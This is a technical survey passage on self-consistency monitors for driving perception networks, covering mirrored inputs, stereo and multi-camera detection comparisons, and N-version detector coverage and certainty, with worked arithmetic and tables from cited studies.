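Some recent systems use flip agreement to decide which depth estimates to rely on. *ZeroStereo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turns single photographs into artificial stereo pairs for training other networks. A depth network estimates the distances. Because some estimates are wrong, each pixel gets a confidence of 1 minus its flip difference, rescaled within the image. Training relies less on the estimated distances where confidence is low, which happens along edges, on thin objects and on surfaces without texture.

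Adding the confidence map to a basic version of the pipeline cut the trained network's average error on KITTI from 1.52 to 1.09 pixels. With the other two improvements already in place, adding the map cut the error only from 1.06 to 1.05, and on a set of indoor scenes the share of pixels off by more than two pixels rose from 6.7% to 7.1%. The map evidently removes some bad training examples, but the rest of the pipeline can also handle many of them.

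In *LangDepth* (Ahani Manghotay and Liang, 2026), a network learns to predict its own flip agreement, which saves the second run during use. The training target for each pixel is

$$a = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d - \log d'|}{0.15}\right)$$

Depths of 20 and 21 metres give an agreement of 0.72, and depths of 20 and 23 metres give 0.39. Because the target uses logarithms, it depends on the ratio of the depths, so a 5% difference counts equally near and far. The network uses the predicted agreement to blend two estimates, one from the details at each pixel and one from the type of scene. Removing the blending changed almost nothing. The share of pixels within 25% of the true depth went from 96.01% to 96.07% on KITTI and stayed at 96.00% indoors. Ahani Manghotay and Liang caution that the predicted agreement is not strictly an estimate of uncertainty.

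### Landmarks

Yang and Patras (2015), in *Mirror, mirror on the wall, tell me, is the error small?*, used mirrored images to test programs that locate body joints and facial points. Comparing the outputs for an image and its mirror image requires flipping the positions back and swapping the left and right labels, because a mirrored left eye looks like a right eye. Suppose a program puts the left eye at pixel 120 in an image 200 pixels wide, and the right eye at pixel 84 in the mirrored image. Flipping 84 gives 116, and swapping the labels makes it the left eye, so the two answers are 4 pixels apart. The mirror error is the average of these distances over all points, divided by the size of the face or body.

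The correlation between mirror error and true error was about 0.7 for two body-pose methods on 1,000 sports photographs, and about 0.6 on two smaller sets. For four face methods, tested on 689 images, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.74. A correlation of 0.7 means that mirror error accounts for roughly half the variation in true error from image to image.

All the methods whose training Yang and Patras controlled had learned from mirrored images as well as originals, which should have made them consistent. The share of joints that the body-pose methods found differed by only around one percentage point between the originals and the mirrored copies. But the answers for an individual image and its mirrored copy often differed, most of all at the wrists, where the typical gap was 18% to 20% of the body's size. Training on an alteration may therefore weaken the check without making it useless.

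This result is limited evidence about current networks for two reasons. The programs predate most deep learning for this task, and the better one placed 62% of joints correctly on the sports photographs, so there were plenty of errors for the mirror test to detect. Yang and Patras also did not compare mirror error with a confidence score from a single run, which did better than label stability when those two were compared.

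The mirror check still can't detect a mistake that the program makes in both images. In body pose estimation, for example, a program might treat a person seen from behind as if they faced the camera, and so swap left and right for every limb. If it does the same in the mirrored image, flipping the positions and swapping the left and right names reproduces the original answer exactly. The mirror error is then zero, although every hand and foot has the wrong name.

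### Segmentation

A segmentation map only needs to be flipped back, and then each pixel has two sets of class probabilities to compare. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which studies blood vessels in medical images, describes disagreement as high along boundaries and thin structures, where segmentation errors are also common. Dropout marks larger regions as mildly uncertain. The same paper cites a 2020 comparison on brain tumours by Mehrtash and colleagues, in which uncertainty from altered copies followed the segmentation error more closely than uncertainty from dropout did.

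Most segmentation errors at object boundaries are harmless in driving, although a surgeon may care about the exact edge of a tumour. A monitor that adds up the disagreement over the image can rank these boundary errors above serious ones. If the outermost ring of pixels on a car 100 pixels wide and 60 high changes class between the two runs, 316 pixels disagree. If a distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 30 high changes entirely from "person" to "road", only 300 do.

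*U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) reports a controlled comparison on real and simulated street scenes. The segmentation network's design stayed fixed while one factor changed at a time: the training data, the part of the network that extracts features, or the source of the repeated outputs. Those outputs came from altered copies, dropout, earlier video frames or combinations of these. Varying the number of outputs as well gave 39 configurations, including a baseline of one ordinary run. One of the tasks was to identify the images where the network had made more mistakes.

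No source of repeated outputs was best in every setting. In some settings the extra runs improved scores by up to about 75% over a single run, while in others they made scores much worse. Combining sources, which should make the errors more varied, helped most with calibration, meaning that predictions made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Otherwise, the combinations did not beat simpler methods. Earlier video frames were often not worth using. Smith and Ferrie conclude that a single run is adequate for some tasks and that several outputs can improve on it considerably under the right conditions. They did not include separately trained networks, so the study does not show whether those would have done better than altered copies.

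A designer can't tell in advance which of these conditions a given road camera will meet. It therefore makes sense to measure the single run's confidence on labelled images first, and to add copies only if they do better on those images.

### Steering

*MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) describes MarMot, a monitor that applies the idea to a network that turns a camera image directly into a steering angle. The monitor uses five relations between outputs. Darkening the image, changing its contrast, adding noise or blurring it should leave the angle almost unchanged, and mirroring the image should reverse the angle's sign. If *s* is the angle for the original and *s*ₘ the angle for the mirrored copy, the score is |*s* + *s*ₘ|. For example, if the network steers 10 degrees to the right on the original and 4 degrees to the left on the mirrored copy, the score is 6.

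Ayerdi and colleagues smoothed each score over the last ten frames and set the alarm threshold 10% above the highest value seen on seven normal laps. They then drove a small rover around two indoor circuits marked with tape and recorded three kinds of problem. In the first, a filter added fog, blur or noise to the camera image. In the second, a person covered a line, shone a torch or put an obstacle on the track. In the third, the network itself was faulty because it had been trained with wrong labels, noisy images or a bad learning rate.

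They also recorded milder versions of each disturbance that the rover survived. The table shows how often a recording had at least one alarm. Results for the first circuit are before the slash, and results for the second are after it.

| Disturbance | Mirroring, rover left the track | Mirroring, rover stayed on | Ten networks, rover left the track | Ten networks, rover stayed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
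| Image filters | 35% / 65% | 50% / 8% | 31% / 37% | 0% / 0% |
| Changes to the track | 44% / 56% | 22% / 44% | 11% / 11% | 0% / 0% |
| Faulty networks | 100% / 100% | 53% / 23% | 53% / 33% | 43% / 13% |

Mirroring caught more failures in every row than an ensemble of ten networks, with two runs per image instead of ten. On undisturbed laps, its false alarm rate was 0% on the first circuit and 10% on the second, compared with 7% and 3% for the ensemble. Dropout caught none of the failures in the first two rows. The best version of SelfOracle, a monitor that reconstructs each image and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of an unfamiliar scene, caught between 9% and 27% of failures.

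The results are less favorable for runs in which the rover stayed on the track. With image filters on the first circuit, mirroring raised an alarm more often in these runs than in those where the rover left the track. Run length may explain part of this, since the harmful filters threw the rover off within about seven seconds, while runs with milder filters lasted a whole lap and left more time for alarms. An alarm about a slightly faulty network is arguably a useful warning even if the rover completes the lap, though someone who has to stop a vehicle at every alarm may disagree.

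The perfect score on faulty networks also needs careful interpretation, because Ayerdi and colleagues set the threshold on a healthy network. An alarm therefore shows that the faulty network is less consistent than the one it replaced, which a few laps in a workshop would reveal before the network was used for driving. Still, the alarms came early enough that requiring them up to four seconds before the rover left the track barely changed the score. With image filters, requiring them one or two seconds ahead badly weakened every monitor.

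The ranking changed in a driving simulator. Mirroring caught 54% of the failures in rain, fog, snow and changing daylight, while the best version of SelfOracle caught all of them. For faulty networks, the contrast relation caught 88% of failures, SelfOracle 79%, mirroring 43% and the ensemble 22%. Both mirroring and the contrast relation had a false alarm rate of 20% there. MarMot's headline results use the best relation for each kind of failure, which a designer would have to know beforehand.

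Mirroring also assumes that driving is symmetrical. The camera has to be in the middle of the vehicle, and the rule fails for overtaking, which usually happens on one side only. On a two-way road, a mirrored image puts the car in the oncoming lane, where a good network ought to steer differently. Even on a symmetrical track, some failures produce perfect agreement. For example, a network that always steers straight ahead has a score of zero on every frame, even where the track bends.

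### Errors that mirroring exposes and errors that it cancels

Distances, positions and angles reveal smaller disagreements between images than class labels do, because even a slight change in them can be measured. As with a detector's boxes, an error that the network repeats in an image and its mirror image can be detected only if the error is to the left or right.

| Output | Repeated error that shows | Repeated error that cancels |
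|---|---|---|
| Depth | Distances too long on the left side of every image | All distances 20% too long |
| Landmarks | All points 5 pixels too far right | All points 5 pixels too low |
| Segmentation | All outlines shifted to the right | Pedestrians in dark clothing labelled as road |
| Steering | A constant pull to the right | Turning 20% too little in every bend |

For many networks, the middle column has fewer entries. Training on mirrored images tends to remove a constant pull to the right, because a pull that helps on one image hurts on its mirrored copy. It doesn't correct turning too little or overestimating distances. After such training, mirroring mainly catches irregular errors, like the shifting wrist predictions on Yang and Patras's photographs. Detecting a wrong scale requires a reference outside the image, such as a second camera mounted a known distance from the first.

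## Comparing detections between stereo and overlapping cameras

A second camera provides another unaltered image, so the network should be about as accurate on it as on the first. Altered copies usually became less faithful as they became more different from the original, and a second camera largely avoids that trade-off. Many vehicles already run their detector on every camera's image, so on those vehicles the comparison needs no extra run. The difference between the two views depends on where the second camera is and which way it points.

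### Carrying a box across a stereo pair

A stereo pair consists of two cameras mounted side by side and pointing the same way. Once software has aligned the images, a point on an object appears in the same row of both, but further left in the right camera's image. The horizontal shift is the disparity, *d*, measured in pixels:

$$d = \frac{fB}{Z}$$

Here *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the distance between the cameras and *Z* the distance to the object. In the KITTI recordings, *f* is about 721 pixels and *B* is 0.54 metres. A car 20 metres away therefore shifts by 721 × 0.54 / 20, or about 19 pixels. The output mapping moves the car's box from the right image 19 pixels to the right before it is compared with the boxes in the left image.

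| Distance to the car | Shift | Width of a 1.8 m car in the image | Difference in viewing angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 39 pixels | 130 pixels | 3.1 degrees |
| 20 m | 19 pixels | 65 pixels | 1.5 degrees |
| 40 m | 10 pixels | 32 pixels | 0.8 degrees |
| 60 m | 6 pixels | 22 pixels | 0.5 degrees |

As the last column shows, at 20 metres the two cameras view the car from directions only 1.5 degrees apart, so both images show the same side of it in the same light, usually with the same parts hidden. A pedestrian in dark clothing is equally dark in both. The two views should therefore be almost equally difficult, and the network should make most of its errors in both, so comparing them won't reveal those errors.

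Some errors will still differ between the two images because their sensor noise differs and the object falls on a different part of the pixel grid in each. In Manfredi and Wang's tests, one-pixel shifts were enough to change detectors' results. A stereo pair is probably more like two neighbouring video frames, between which Tung and colleagues saw detections appear and disappear, than like two independent observations.

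The known distance between the cameras does help detect one error that mirroring cancels. A depth network that makes every distance 20% too long places a car 20 metres away at 24 metres in both images. A car at 24 metres should shift by only 16 pixels between the images, but the detector's two boxes lie 19 pixels apart. This 3-pixel difference reveals the wrong scale if the boxes are accurate to about a pixel. At 60 metres the difference shrinks to about 1 pixel, which is too small to rely on.

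A stereo comparison can miss errors that are the same in both images. If a detector draws every box 10 pixels too far to the right, the distance between the boxes stays correct and they still coincide after the shift. Mirroring would expose that error.

### A monitor for missed cars

*Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) describes a monitor that looks for cars a detector finds in one image of a stereo pair but misses in the other.

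1. Run the same detector on both images.
2. Compute the disparity at every pixel with semi-global block matching, a conventional algorithm that compares small patches of the two images and needs no training.
3. Shift each box from the right image into the left one by the median disparity inside the box.
4. Match the shifted boxes with the left image's own boxes, using the Hungarian algorithm and requiring an IoU of at least 0.5.
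5. Treat every shifted box that has no match as a suspected miss in the left image.
6. Let a trained classifier decide which suspicions to keep.

The median matters because a box always contains some background. If 70% of its pixels show the car at 20 metres and the rest show a wall at 50 metres, the median disparity is still the car's 19 pixels, but the mean is about 16, which would put the box 3 pixels out of place.

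An unmatched box could also mean that the detector reported a car in the right image where there is none. Ramanagopal and colleagues assume instead that it missed a car in the left image, because detectors of this kind miss far more objects than they falsely report. They also point out that false detections are easier to notice in road tests, since the car brakes or swerves for no reason. This assumption provides a reason to trust one view over the other, which a comparison of class labels does not.

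The assumption sometimes fails. False suspicions can also arise when another object hides a car from the left camera only, or when the disparity is wrong, which affects small boxes most. Suppose a fence 25 metres away covers most of a box around a car at 60 metres. The median disparity is then about 16 pixels instead of 6, and the shifted box overlaps the matching box in the other image with an IoU of only about 0.4. The monitor would report a miss although the detector found the car in both images.

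The classifier in the last step is a random forest of 30 decision trees, which vote on the result. It uses 11 numbers for each suspicion. Five are the box's two position coordinates, width, height and confidence. The other six are how many of the left image's boxes overlap it, by how much and with what confidence, and the same three numbers for the other shifted boxes. The overlaps, position and size were the most useful.

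Ramanagopal and colleagues used a game engine to get the labels for training the forest. They produced 104 driving sequences with 80,655 stereo pairs, trained the forest on 12 sequences and tested it on the other 92. They then applied the whole system, without retraining, to real street scenes from KITTI. The three detectors had also been trained only on game images. SSD was the least accurate and RRC the most.

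The table gives the average precision of the alarms. If the monitor flags every unmatched box, this is the share of unmatched boxes that are real misses. With the forest, it is the share of flagged boxes that are real misses, averaged as the monitor goes from flagging only the most suspicious boxes to flagging all of them.

| Detector | KITTI, unfiltered | KITTI, filtered | Game images, unfiltered | Game images, filtered |
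|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| RRC | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

For RRC, about four in five disagreements pointed to a car the detector had missed, even before filtering. That is a much higher rate than for most altered copies. For the two weaker detectors, the rate before filtering was only about half, and the forest made a large difference. A plausible reason is that weaker detectors put more boxes on things that are not cars, and such boxes often appear in only one image. Faster R-CNN made so many confident mistakes of this kind that Ramanagopal and colleagues ignored all its boxes with a confidence below 0.98, compared with 0.5 for the other two detectors.

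The KITTI columns deserve more weight than the game columns because the game's second images are closer to altered copies than to photographs from another position. Ramanagopal and colleagues built them from the game engine's depth data and painted in the gaps, rather than rendering the scene from a second camera.

The paper's abstract reports 0.94 for KITTI, but that figure is for a different check, which tracks each car from frame to frame and flags where the detector misses it. The corresponding stereo result is 0.88.

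### The misses that never become disagreements

Ramanagopal and colleagues computed the average precision of 0.88 over the disagreements alone, so it does not measure the share of missed cars that the monitor found. Suppose a detector misses 1,000 cars, 800 of them in both images and 200 in only one. A monitor that flags exactly those 200 has a perfect average precision of 1 but has found only a fifth of the misses. The researchers acknowledge that the system cannot reveal an object that the detector never detects.

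Another result in the paper allows a rough estimate of how many misses the system recovered. Ramanagopal and colleagues added the cars flagged by stereo and tracking together to each detector's output on KITTI and recomputed the F1 score. RRC's score rose from 84.0% to 87.5%. If almost every box, old or new, was on a real car, the share of cars found rose from about 72% to about 78%, and the two checks together recovered about 20% of the cars that RRC had missed. The same arithmetic gives about 11% for SSD and 4% for Faster R-CNN.

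These figures are crude, since some recovered cars may not have counted because the shifted box was badly placed, and the forest may have rejected others. Still, the two-view check also caught 20% for the hypothetical network whose errors were concentrated in a few scenes, and the method here used two kinds of comparison rather than one.

For RRC on KITTI, stereo flagged 1,509 misses and tracking flagged 1,335, but both flagged only 493 of the same misses. Many of the 842 that only tracking flagged were probably cars that the detector had found a moment earlier but now missed in both stereo images, so comparing those images could not reveal the error. A tenth of a second of driving evidently can change the view in ways that the half metre between the stereo cameras does not.

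Block matching does not share the detector's weaknesses because it doesn't rely on a learned idea of what a car looks like. It measures the distance to an unfamiliar object as readily as to a familiar one, if the surface has enough texture. The monitor uses these distances only to move boxes, but they could also reveal a solid object on the road 20 metres ahead where neither image has a box. This would catch some errors that the detector makes in both images, but it would no longer be a self-consistency check because it would compare the network with a different method.

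Computing the 11 numbers and running the forest takes about 5 milliseconds per frame. This excludes the time for the disparity map and the second run of the detector, though a car with stereo cameras may need the disparity map anyway.

### Cameras that point in different directions

Most automated cars have a ring of outward-facing cameras whose images overlap only at the edges. A horizontal shift is no longer enough to map a box from one image to the next. *ORA3D* (Roh, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual method, which works through three-dimensional space. The first camera's calibration turns a pixel into a direction, and an estimated distance turns that direction into a point. The second camera's known position and orientation then determine where the point falls in its image.

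For example, a front camera has a focal length of 1,260 pixels, and a neighbouring camera sits half a metre to its right and faces 55 degrees further right. A pedestrian stands 10 metres from the front camera, 30 degrees right of straight ahead.

1. From the front camera, the pedestrian is 5.0 metres to the right and 8.7 metres ahead.
2. From the neighbour's position, this becomes 4.5 metres to the right and 8.7 metres ahead, which is 27.5 degrees to the right.
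3. The neighbour faces 55 degrees to the right, so the pedestrian appears 27.5 degrees to the left of its centre line.
4. In its image, that is 1,260 × tan(27.5°), or about 657 pixels left of centre.

If the distance estimate is 12 metres instead of 10, the result changes to 645 pixels. A pedestrian half a metre wide fills about 73 pixels there, so a 12-pixel error still leaves an IoU of about 0.72. The transfer still works with a mediocre distance estimate because the cameras are close together.

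The comparison tolerates calibration errors much less well. If the neighbouring camera has twisted by one degree in its mount, the box lands 28 pixels out of place, the IoU drops to about 0.45, and the monitor falsely reports a miss. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 taxonomy of sensor faults, describes such faults as shifting positions while each sensor still appears healthy. A cross-camera check could at least help diagnose the twist, because it displaces every box in the same direction, unlike a detector's misses.

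Timing faults cause similar problems. The same taxonomy lists frozen frames and delays among the faults that corrupt data before the system combines it. If one image of a stereo pair is 50 milliseconds older than the other, a car crossing the road at 50 kilometres per hour moves 0.7 metres between them. At a distance of 20 metres, that movement shifts the car by 25 pixels in the KITTI images, which is more than its whole stereo disparity.

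Occlusion can also cause disagreements when the detector is right in both images. For example, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van may be visible to only one camera. On a car, where the cameras are about half a metre apart, this mostly affects nearby objects, but roadside cameras can be tens of metres apart. *MIC-BEV* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) shows a simulated night scene in which a truck partly hides a pedestrian from one roadside camera while another has a clear view. Two cameras 30 metres apart see a car 30 metres in front of their midpoint from directions 53 degrees apart, compared with 1.5 degrees for the stereo pair at 20 metres. With views that different, the detector should fail in both at once far less often. The views also show different sides of the car, so a designer would have to compare positions on the ground instead of boxes in the image.

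Two recent systems match objects between cameras without relying on a distance estimate. In *Joint object detection and re-identification for 3D obstacle multi-camera systems*, Cortés, Beltrán and colleagues (2023) gave a detector an extra branch that describes each detected object as a list of numbers. Training makes the lists similar for two images of the same object and different for images of different objects. The system then pairs boxes from neighbouring cameras if their lists are similar, and merges the laser measurements for each pair. In overlap areas, this improved car detection by more than 5% compared with ordinary duplicate removal. If used as a monitor, the matching could fail on the same objects as the detector, because both depend on the same internal features.

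The system in *Hard-Region Supervision* (Yang, 2026) labels every pixel in video from five overlapping cameras. A car on the boundary between two cameras gets two separate identities, which have to be linked. Yang aligned each pair of neighbouring images with a homography, a transformation that maps one flat picture onto another, and linked two objects if they had the same predicted class and their predicted outlines overlapped enough. The alignment used only the images, so a wrong output from the network could not distort it. Replacing the links with the true ones barely changed the result.

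Yang's purpose was to keep identities consistent, and for that a bad alignment causes only a missed link. In a monitor, every missed link would be a false alarm. The good result is still encouraging, because it suggests that matching is not the main obstacle to comparing cameras.

### How little the cameras share

Suppose six cameras, each with a 70-degree field of view, are evenly spaced around a car. Their fields of view add up to 420 degrees, so 60 of the 360 degrees around the car, or about 17%, appear in two images. This fits with Roh and colleagues' estimate that the shared region is less than 20% for nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes recorded with six cameras.

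In *DETR3D*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that 18,147 labelled objects in the nuScenes validation scenes, or 9.7% of the total, had centres visible to more than one camera. A check between neighbouring cameras therefore has nothing to compare for about nine objects in ten. If the check exposed a fifth of the misses in the overlaps, and misses were equally common everywhere, it would expose about 2% of all misses.

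Overlap this small also makes training difficult. *Rebenchmarking Unsupervised Monocular 3D Occupancy Prediction* (2026) examines networks that learn the layout of a scene without labels by comparing camera views. These networks had trouble learning anything stable from nuScenes, whose cameras have a 64-degree field of view according to the paper, but the same methods worked on recordings with a 103-degree field of view.

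A manufacturer can instead arrange the cameras so that everything the front camera shows also appears in another image. The car that recorded *WayveScenes101* (2024) has a front camera with a 70-degree view and wide-angle cameras to either side, about 0.9 and 1.2 metres away, which provide this coverage. At 20 metres, the viewing directions differ by about 3 degrees, which is twice the difference for the KITTI pair but still small.

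### Detectors do worse where cameras overlap

The overlap lies at the edges of the images, where an object is often cut in two. *Graph-DETR3D* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured how this affects two detectors that predict 3D boxes. FCOS3D processes each camera's image separately, while DETR3D processes all six together. The table gives each detector's mean average precision on nuScenes, out of 100.

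| Detector | All objects | Objects in one image only | Objects in the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.1 | 32.2 | 22.6 |
| DETR3D | 32.5 | 32.9 | 23.3 |

Both lost more than 9 points in the only region where two cameras show the same object, even though DETR3D had two images of the object to work with there. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to objects cut off by the image edge. A test in the 2023 paper *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* supports this explanation. The test supplied detectors with images from only some of the cameras and sorted the objects by how much of them the image edge cut off. On a combined accuracy score out of 100, DETR3D fell from 37.7 for the least truncated objects to 29.2 for the most truncated ones.

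Truncation makes detections less accurate in both views, which adds errors to each side of the monitor's comparison. It also creates disagreement even when both detections are correct. If one camera shows the front half of a car and its neighbour shows the rear half, two perfectly drawn boxes barely overlap after the transfer.

Later designs narrowed the gap but did not close it. DETR3D collects information about each object from a single point, the estimated centre of its box. For a car cut off at the edge of an image, that point may lie in only one image. Chen and colleagues had the network also collect information from several surrounding points, so that some of them fall in the other image. Compared with a newly trained DETR3D, this raised precision from 25.0 to 28.1 for objects in the overlap and from 33.3 to 34.1 for objects in a single image.

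Roh and colleagues changed the training instead. They made the network also estimate the disparity between neighbouring images where they overlap, and they penalised it if a second network could tell from its internal features whether an object lay in an overlap. Precision in the overlaps rose from 23.1 to 26.4, and the average position error fell from 0.83 to 0.68 metres. They attributed the original weakness to the way such networks tend to identify objects separately in each image and make little use of the fact that the same object appears in two.

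These numbers are several years old, and detectors have since improved. With the same kind of image-processing backbone, DETR3D reached a precision of 41 on nuScenes as a whole, and *CAM3DNet* (2026) reaches 57. Better detectors make fewer errors in the overlaps too, but image edges still cut off parts of cars, so the difference between the regions probably remains.

### Networks that merge the cameras internally

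FCOS3D produces a separate list of boxes for each camera, and a final step removes duplicates in the overlaps. A monitor could read the lists before that step and check whether each box in an overlap has a match in the other camera's list. DETR3D and most of its successors don't produce separate lists for each camera.

DETR3D starts from a fixed set of guesses about where objects might be. It projects the estimated centre of each guess into all six camera images, collects the internal features at those points, and averages them over the cameras in which the centre is visible. It then refines the guess and repeats these steps through six layers, after which each guess yields one box. If one camera's features indicate a pedestrian and another's indicate empty pavement, the averaging removes the contradiction before the network produces any output.

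Merging the views from overlapping cameras improves accuracy somewhat. DETR3D, which merges them, scored 26.8 in the overlaps, compared with 22.9 for FCOS3D, when both detectors started from the same pretrained weights. Similarly, averaging views was more useful for classifiers than measuring the disagreement between them. However, a designer who merges the cameras no longer has separate detections to compare.

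The network in *MIC-BEV* learns how much weight to give each camera at each point on the ground. In simulated tests with one camera blurred or missing, its precision fell from 79.3 to 73.4, while DETR3D's fell from 70.1 to 54.0. The smaller drop is safer, but output that stays plausible also gives less warning that a camera has failed. The learned weights might provide that warning, since Zhang and colleagues found that they shift away from degraded images.

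A designer could recover separate outputs by running the merged network again with some cameras left out. The second run would be less accurate, by an amount that depends on the network and the cameras removed. *Benchmarking Multi-View BEV Object Detection with Mixed Pinhole and Fisheye Cameras* (2026) found that the detector BEVDet lost only 3.7% of its precision without the front-left camera, while two others lost more. With both front cameras off, PETR, the most robust of the three, kept 61% of its original precision.

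Running on one camera is worse. In *Improved Single Camera BEV Perception Using Multi-Camera Training* (2024), a network trained on six cameras had a precision of 10 out of 100 when it received just the front image. Special training raised the precision by about a quarter. Any drop in accuracy from removing cameras causes false alarms, as it did with heavily altered copies. The two runs would also still share every weight and, unless each used a single camera, some of their images.

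### Few monitors use a second camera

There is little evidence that comparing detections between cameras can catch a detector's errors. Most of it comes from experiments by Ramanagopal and colleagues, who tested one class of object, used detectors that are now long outdated, and did not report what share of all misses stereo caught. The overview of runtime monitors in *Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (2023) cites only one work on inconsistencies over time or between stereo images. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how many detection errors are exposed by comparing the overlapping cameras around a car, or how many false alarms this raises.

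The most similar system, described in *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), uses the overlapping views of three cameras at two successive moments to recognise manipulated images in a driving simulator. It is a classifier trained on labelled examples of three attacks. It assesses the state of the images and does not compare detections, so it would not reveal that a detector had missed a pedestrian in a good image.

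*Enabling Cross-Camera Collaboration for Video Analytics on Distributed Smart Cameras*, a 2024 paper, describes a system that follows objects through the views of several fixed cameras. When an object suddenly disappears from one view, the system looks up where the other cameras last showed it and uses their detections to fill in the missing one. The system treats the disappearance as an occlusion and corrects for it, while a monitor would report a possible error.

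Most recent work on missed objects trains a monitor on labelled misses instead of comparing detections between cameras. The TRIM monitor of Yatbaz and colleagues is trained this way, and so is *LFA* (2026), which uses the misses of a camera detector. *LFA* needs only one camera and one run, and it can in principle flag a pedestrian who has no box in any view.

Some monitors exclude the part of the image that a cross-camera check would need. *PerceMon* (2021) raises an alarm when an object detected in earlier frames vanishes, but it ignores objects near the image edges because they may have left the picture. On a car with a ring of cameras, an object that leaves one camera's picture should appear in the next camera's. By checking there, a monitor could distinguish objects that had left the first picture from objects the network had missed.

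## One network on several inputs compared with several networks

Comparing cameras means running the same network on different images. For about the same computing time, a designer could instead run two different networks on one image. *N-version Machine Learning System*, a web page from the Laboratory for System Dependability at the University of Tsukuba, describes three designs for a car with two cameras: two networks on one image, one network on two images, and two networks with one image each. The best design is the one whose errors overlap least, and designers can identify it only by measuring the overlap.

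### Coverage and certainty

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measure the overlap with two numbers, coverage and certainty. Coverage is the share of objects that at least one version (one network running on one input) gets right, and certainty is the share that all versions get right.

In one example, an image shows a person, a bike and a dog. Both versions find the person, only one finds the bike, and neither finds the dog, so coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. Older measures, which count a whole image as wrong if it contains any error, give 0 for both.

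The full definitions also include false boxes. For each image, let *O* be the list of all real objects plus every false box that any version reports. Let *E*ᵢ be the errors of version *i*, meaning the objects it misses and the false boxes it reports. Then, averaged over all images,

$$\text{coverage} = 1 - \frac{|\bigcap_i E_i|}{|O|}, \qquad \text{certainty} = 1 - \frac{|\bigcup_i E_i|}{|O|}$$

Any voting rule that chooses among the versions' outputs scores between the certainty and the coverage. It can't exceed the coverage because it can't recover an answer that no version got right, and it can't fall below the certainty because it never discards an answer that all versions got right. In the example, keeping every box gives 2/3, and keeping only boxes that both versions report gives 1/3.

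A rule that only counts votes usually cannot reach the upper limit. A real object found by only one of two detectors gets one vote, and so does a false box reported by only one of them, so a rule that keeps the object also keeps the false box.

Coverage can also rise when a new version finds no additional objects. Suppose a detector finds two of three objects, so its coverage is 0.67. A second detector misses the same object and adds a false box. The list now has four entries, only one of which is a shared error, so coverage rises to 0.75. This makes sense if coverage is treated as a limit on what voting can achieve, because the first detector correctly reported nothing where the false box is. However, a detector with many false boxes of its own can look more complementary than it is.

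### Five cameras against five detectors

Nagao and Machida recorded 2,000 images from each of five cameras in CARLA, a driving simulator that labels every object automatically. One camera sat in the middle of the car, and the others 0.3 and 0.6 metres to either side. They started with a small detector, YOLOv8n, on the central camera. They then compared running YOLOv8n on more cameras with running more detectors on the central image, adding RT-DETR, RetinaNet, FCOS and SSD in that order.

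| Versions | Coverage, more cameras | Coverage, more detectors | Certainty, more cameras | Certainty, more detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.904 | 0.767 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.867 | 0.932 | 0.739 | 0.700 |
| 4 | 0.886 | 0.950 | 0.704 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.903 | 0.956 | 0.687 | 0.628 |

The rate of shared errors is 1 minus coverage. A second camera lowered it by a fifth, from 19.4% to 15.5%, while a second detector halved it to 9.6%. Three cameras lowered it by 31% and three detectors by 65%, and even five cameras did no better than two detectors.

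The same figures show the limits of what a monitor could achieve. Suppose the car acts on YOLOv8n's output for the central camera, and an alarm goes off when a second version disagrees. For each second version, the next table gives the largest share of YOLOv8n's errors it could expose and the fewest false alarms it could raise per 100 entries in the list of objects and false boxes. The exact values depend on how many false boxes the second version adds.

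| Second version | Coverage | Errors exposed, at most | False alarms per 100 entries, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n, camera 0.3 m to the left | 0.845 | 20% | 3.9 |
| YOLOv5n | 0.845 | 20% | 5.6 |
| SSD | 0.847 | 21% | 8.1 |
| YOLOv11n | 0.855 | 25% | 3.8 |
| RetinaNet | 0.900 | 48% | 4.5 |
| RT-DETR | 0.904 | 51% | 8.1 |
| FCOS | 0.922 | 60% | 7.7 |

The benefit of adding a second network depends on which network it is. The two close relatives of YOLOv8n added little more coverage than a second camera did. The same was true of SSD, which has a different design but was the least accurate detector in the main comparison. All three YOLO networks together reached a coverage of 0.869, almost the same as one YOLO network on three cameras. RetinaNet, the most accurate detector when used alone, could expose more than twice as many errors as the second camera, with only slightly more false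 alarms.

FCOS's lead may be partly due to false boxes. Of the 21 pairs that Nagao and Machida tested, FCOS and SSD had the highest coverage, at 0.929. But keeping every box from both gave a mean average precision of 0.551, lower than the 0.570 of FCOS alone. As a third detector, they recommend one that has low certainty with each of the first two. Adding RT-DETR to FCOS and SSD on this basis gave the highest coverage of any trio, 0.947, though adding YOLOv11n instead gave 0.941.

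### A handicap for the side cameras

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the side cameras, because Nagao and Machida scored every camera against the objects' positions in the central image and describe no output mapping that would shift the other cameras' boxes to match. YOLOv8n's mean average precision fell from 0.522 on the central camera to about 0.39 on the cameras 0.3 metres away and between 0.21 and 0.24 on those 0.6 metres away. Moving a camera 0.6 metres sideways hardly makes a road scene that much harder. Nagao and Machida attribute the drop to objects that are displaced or hidden in the side views.

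Displacement alone could do much of this damage. If an object is *w* metres wide and the cameras are *B* metres apart, the IoU between its perfect boxes in the two images is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{w-B}{w+B}$$

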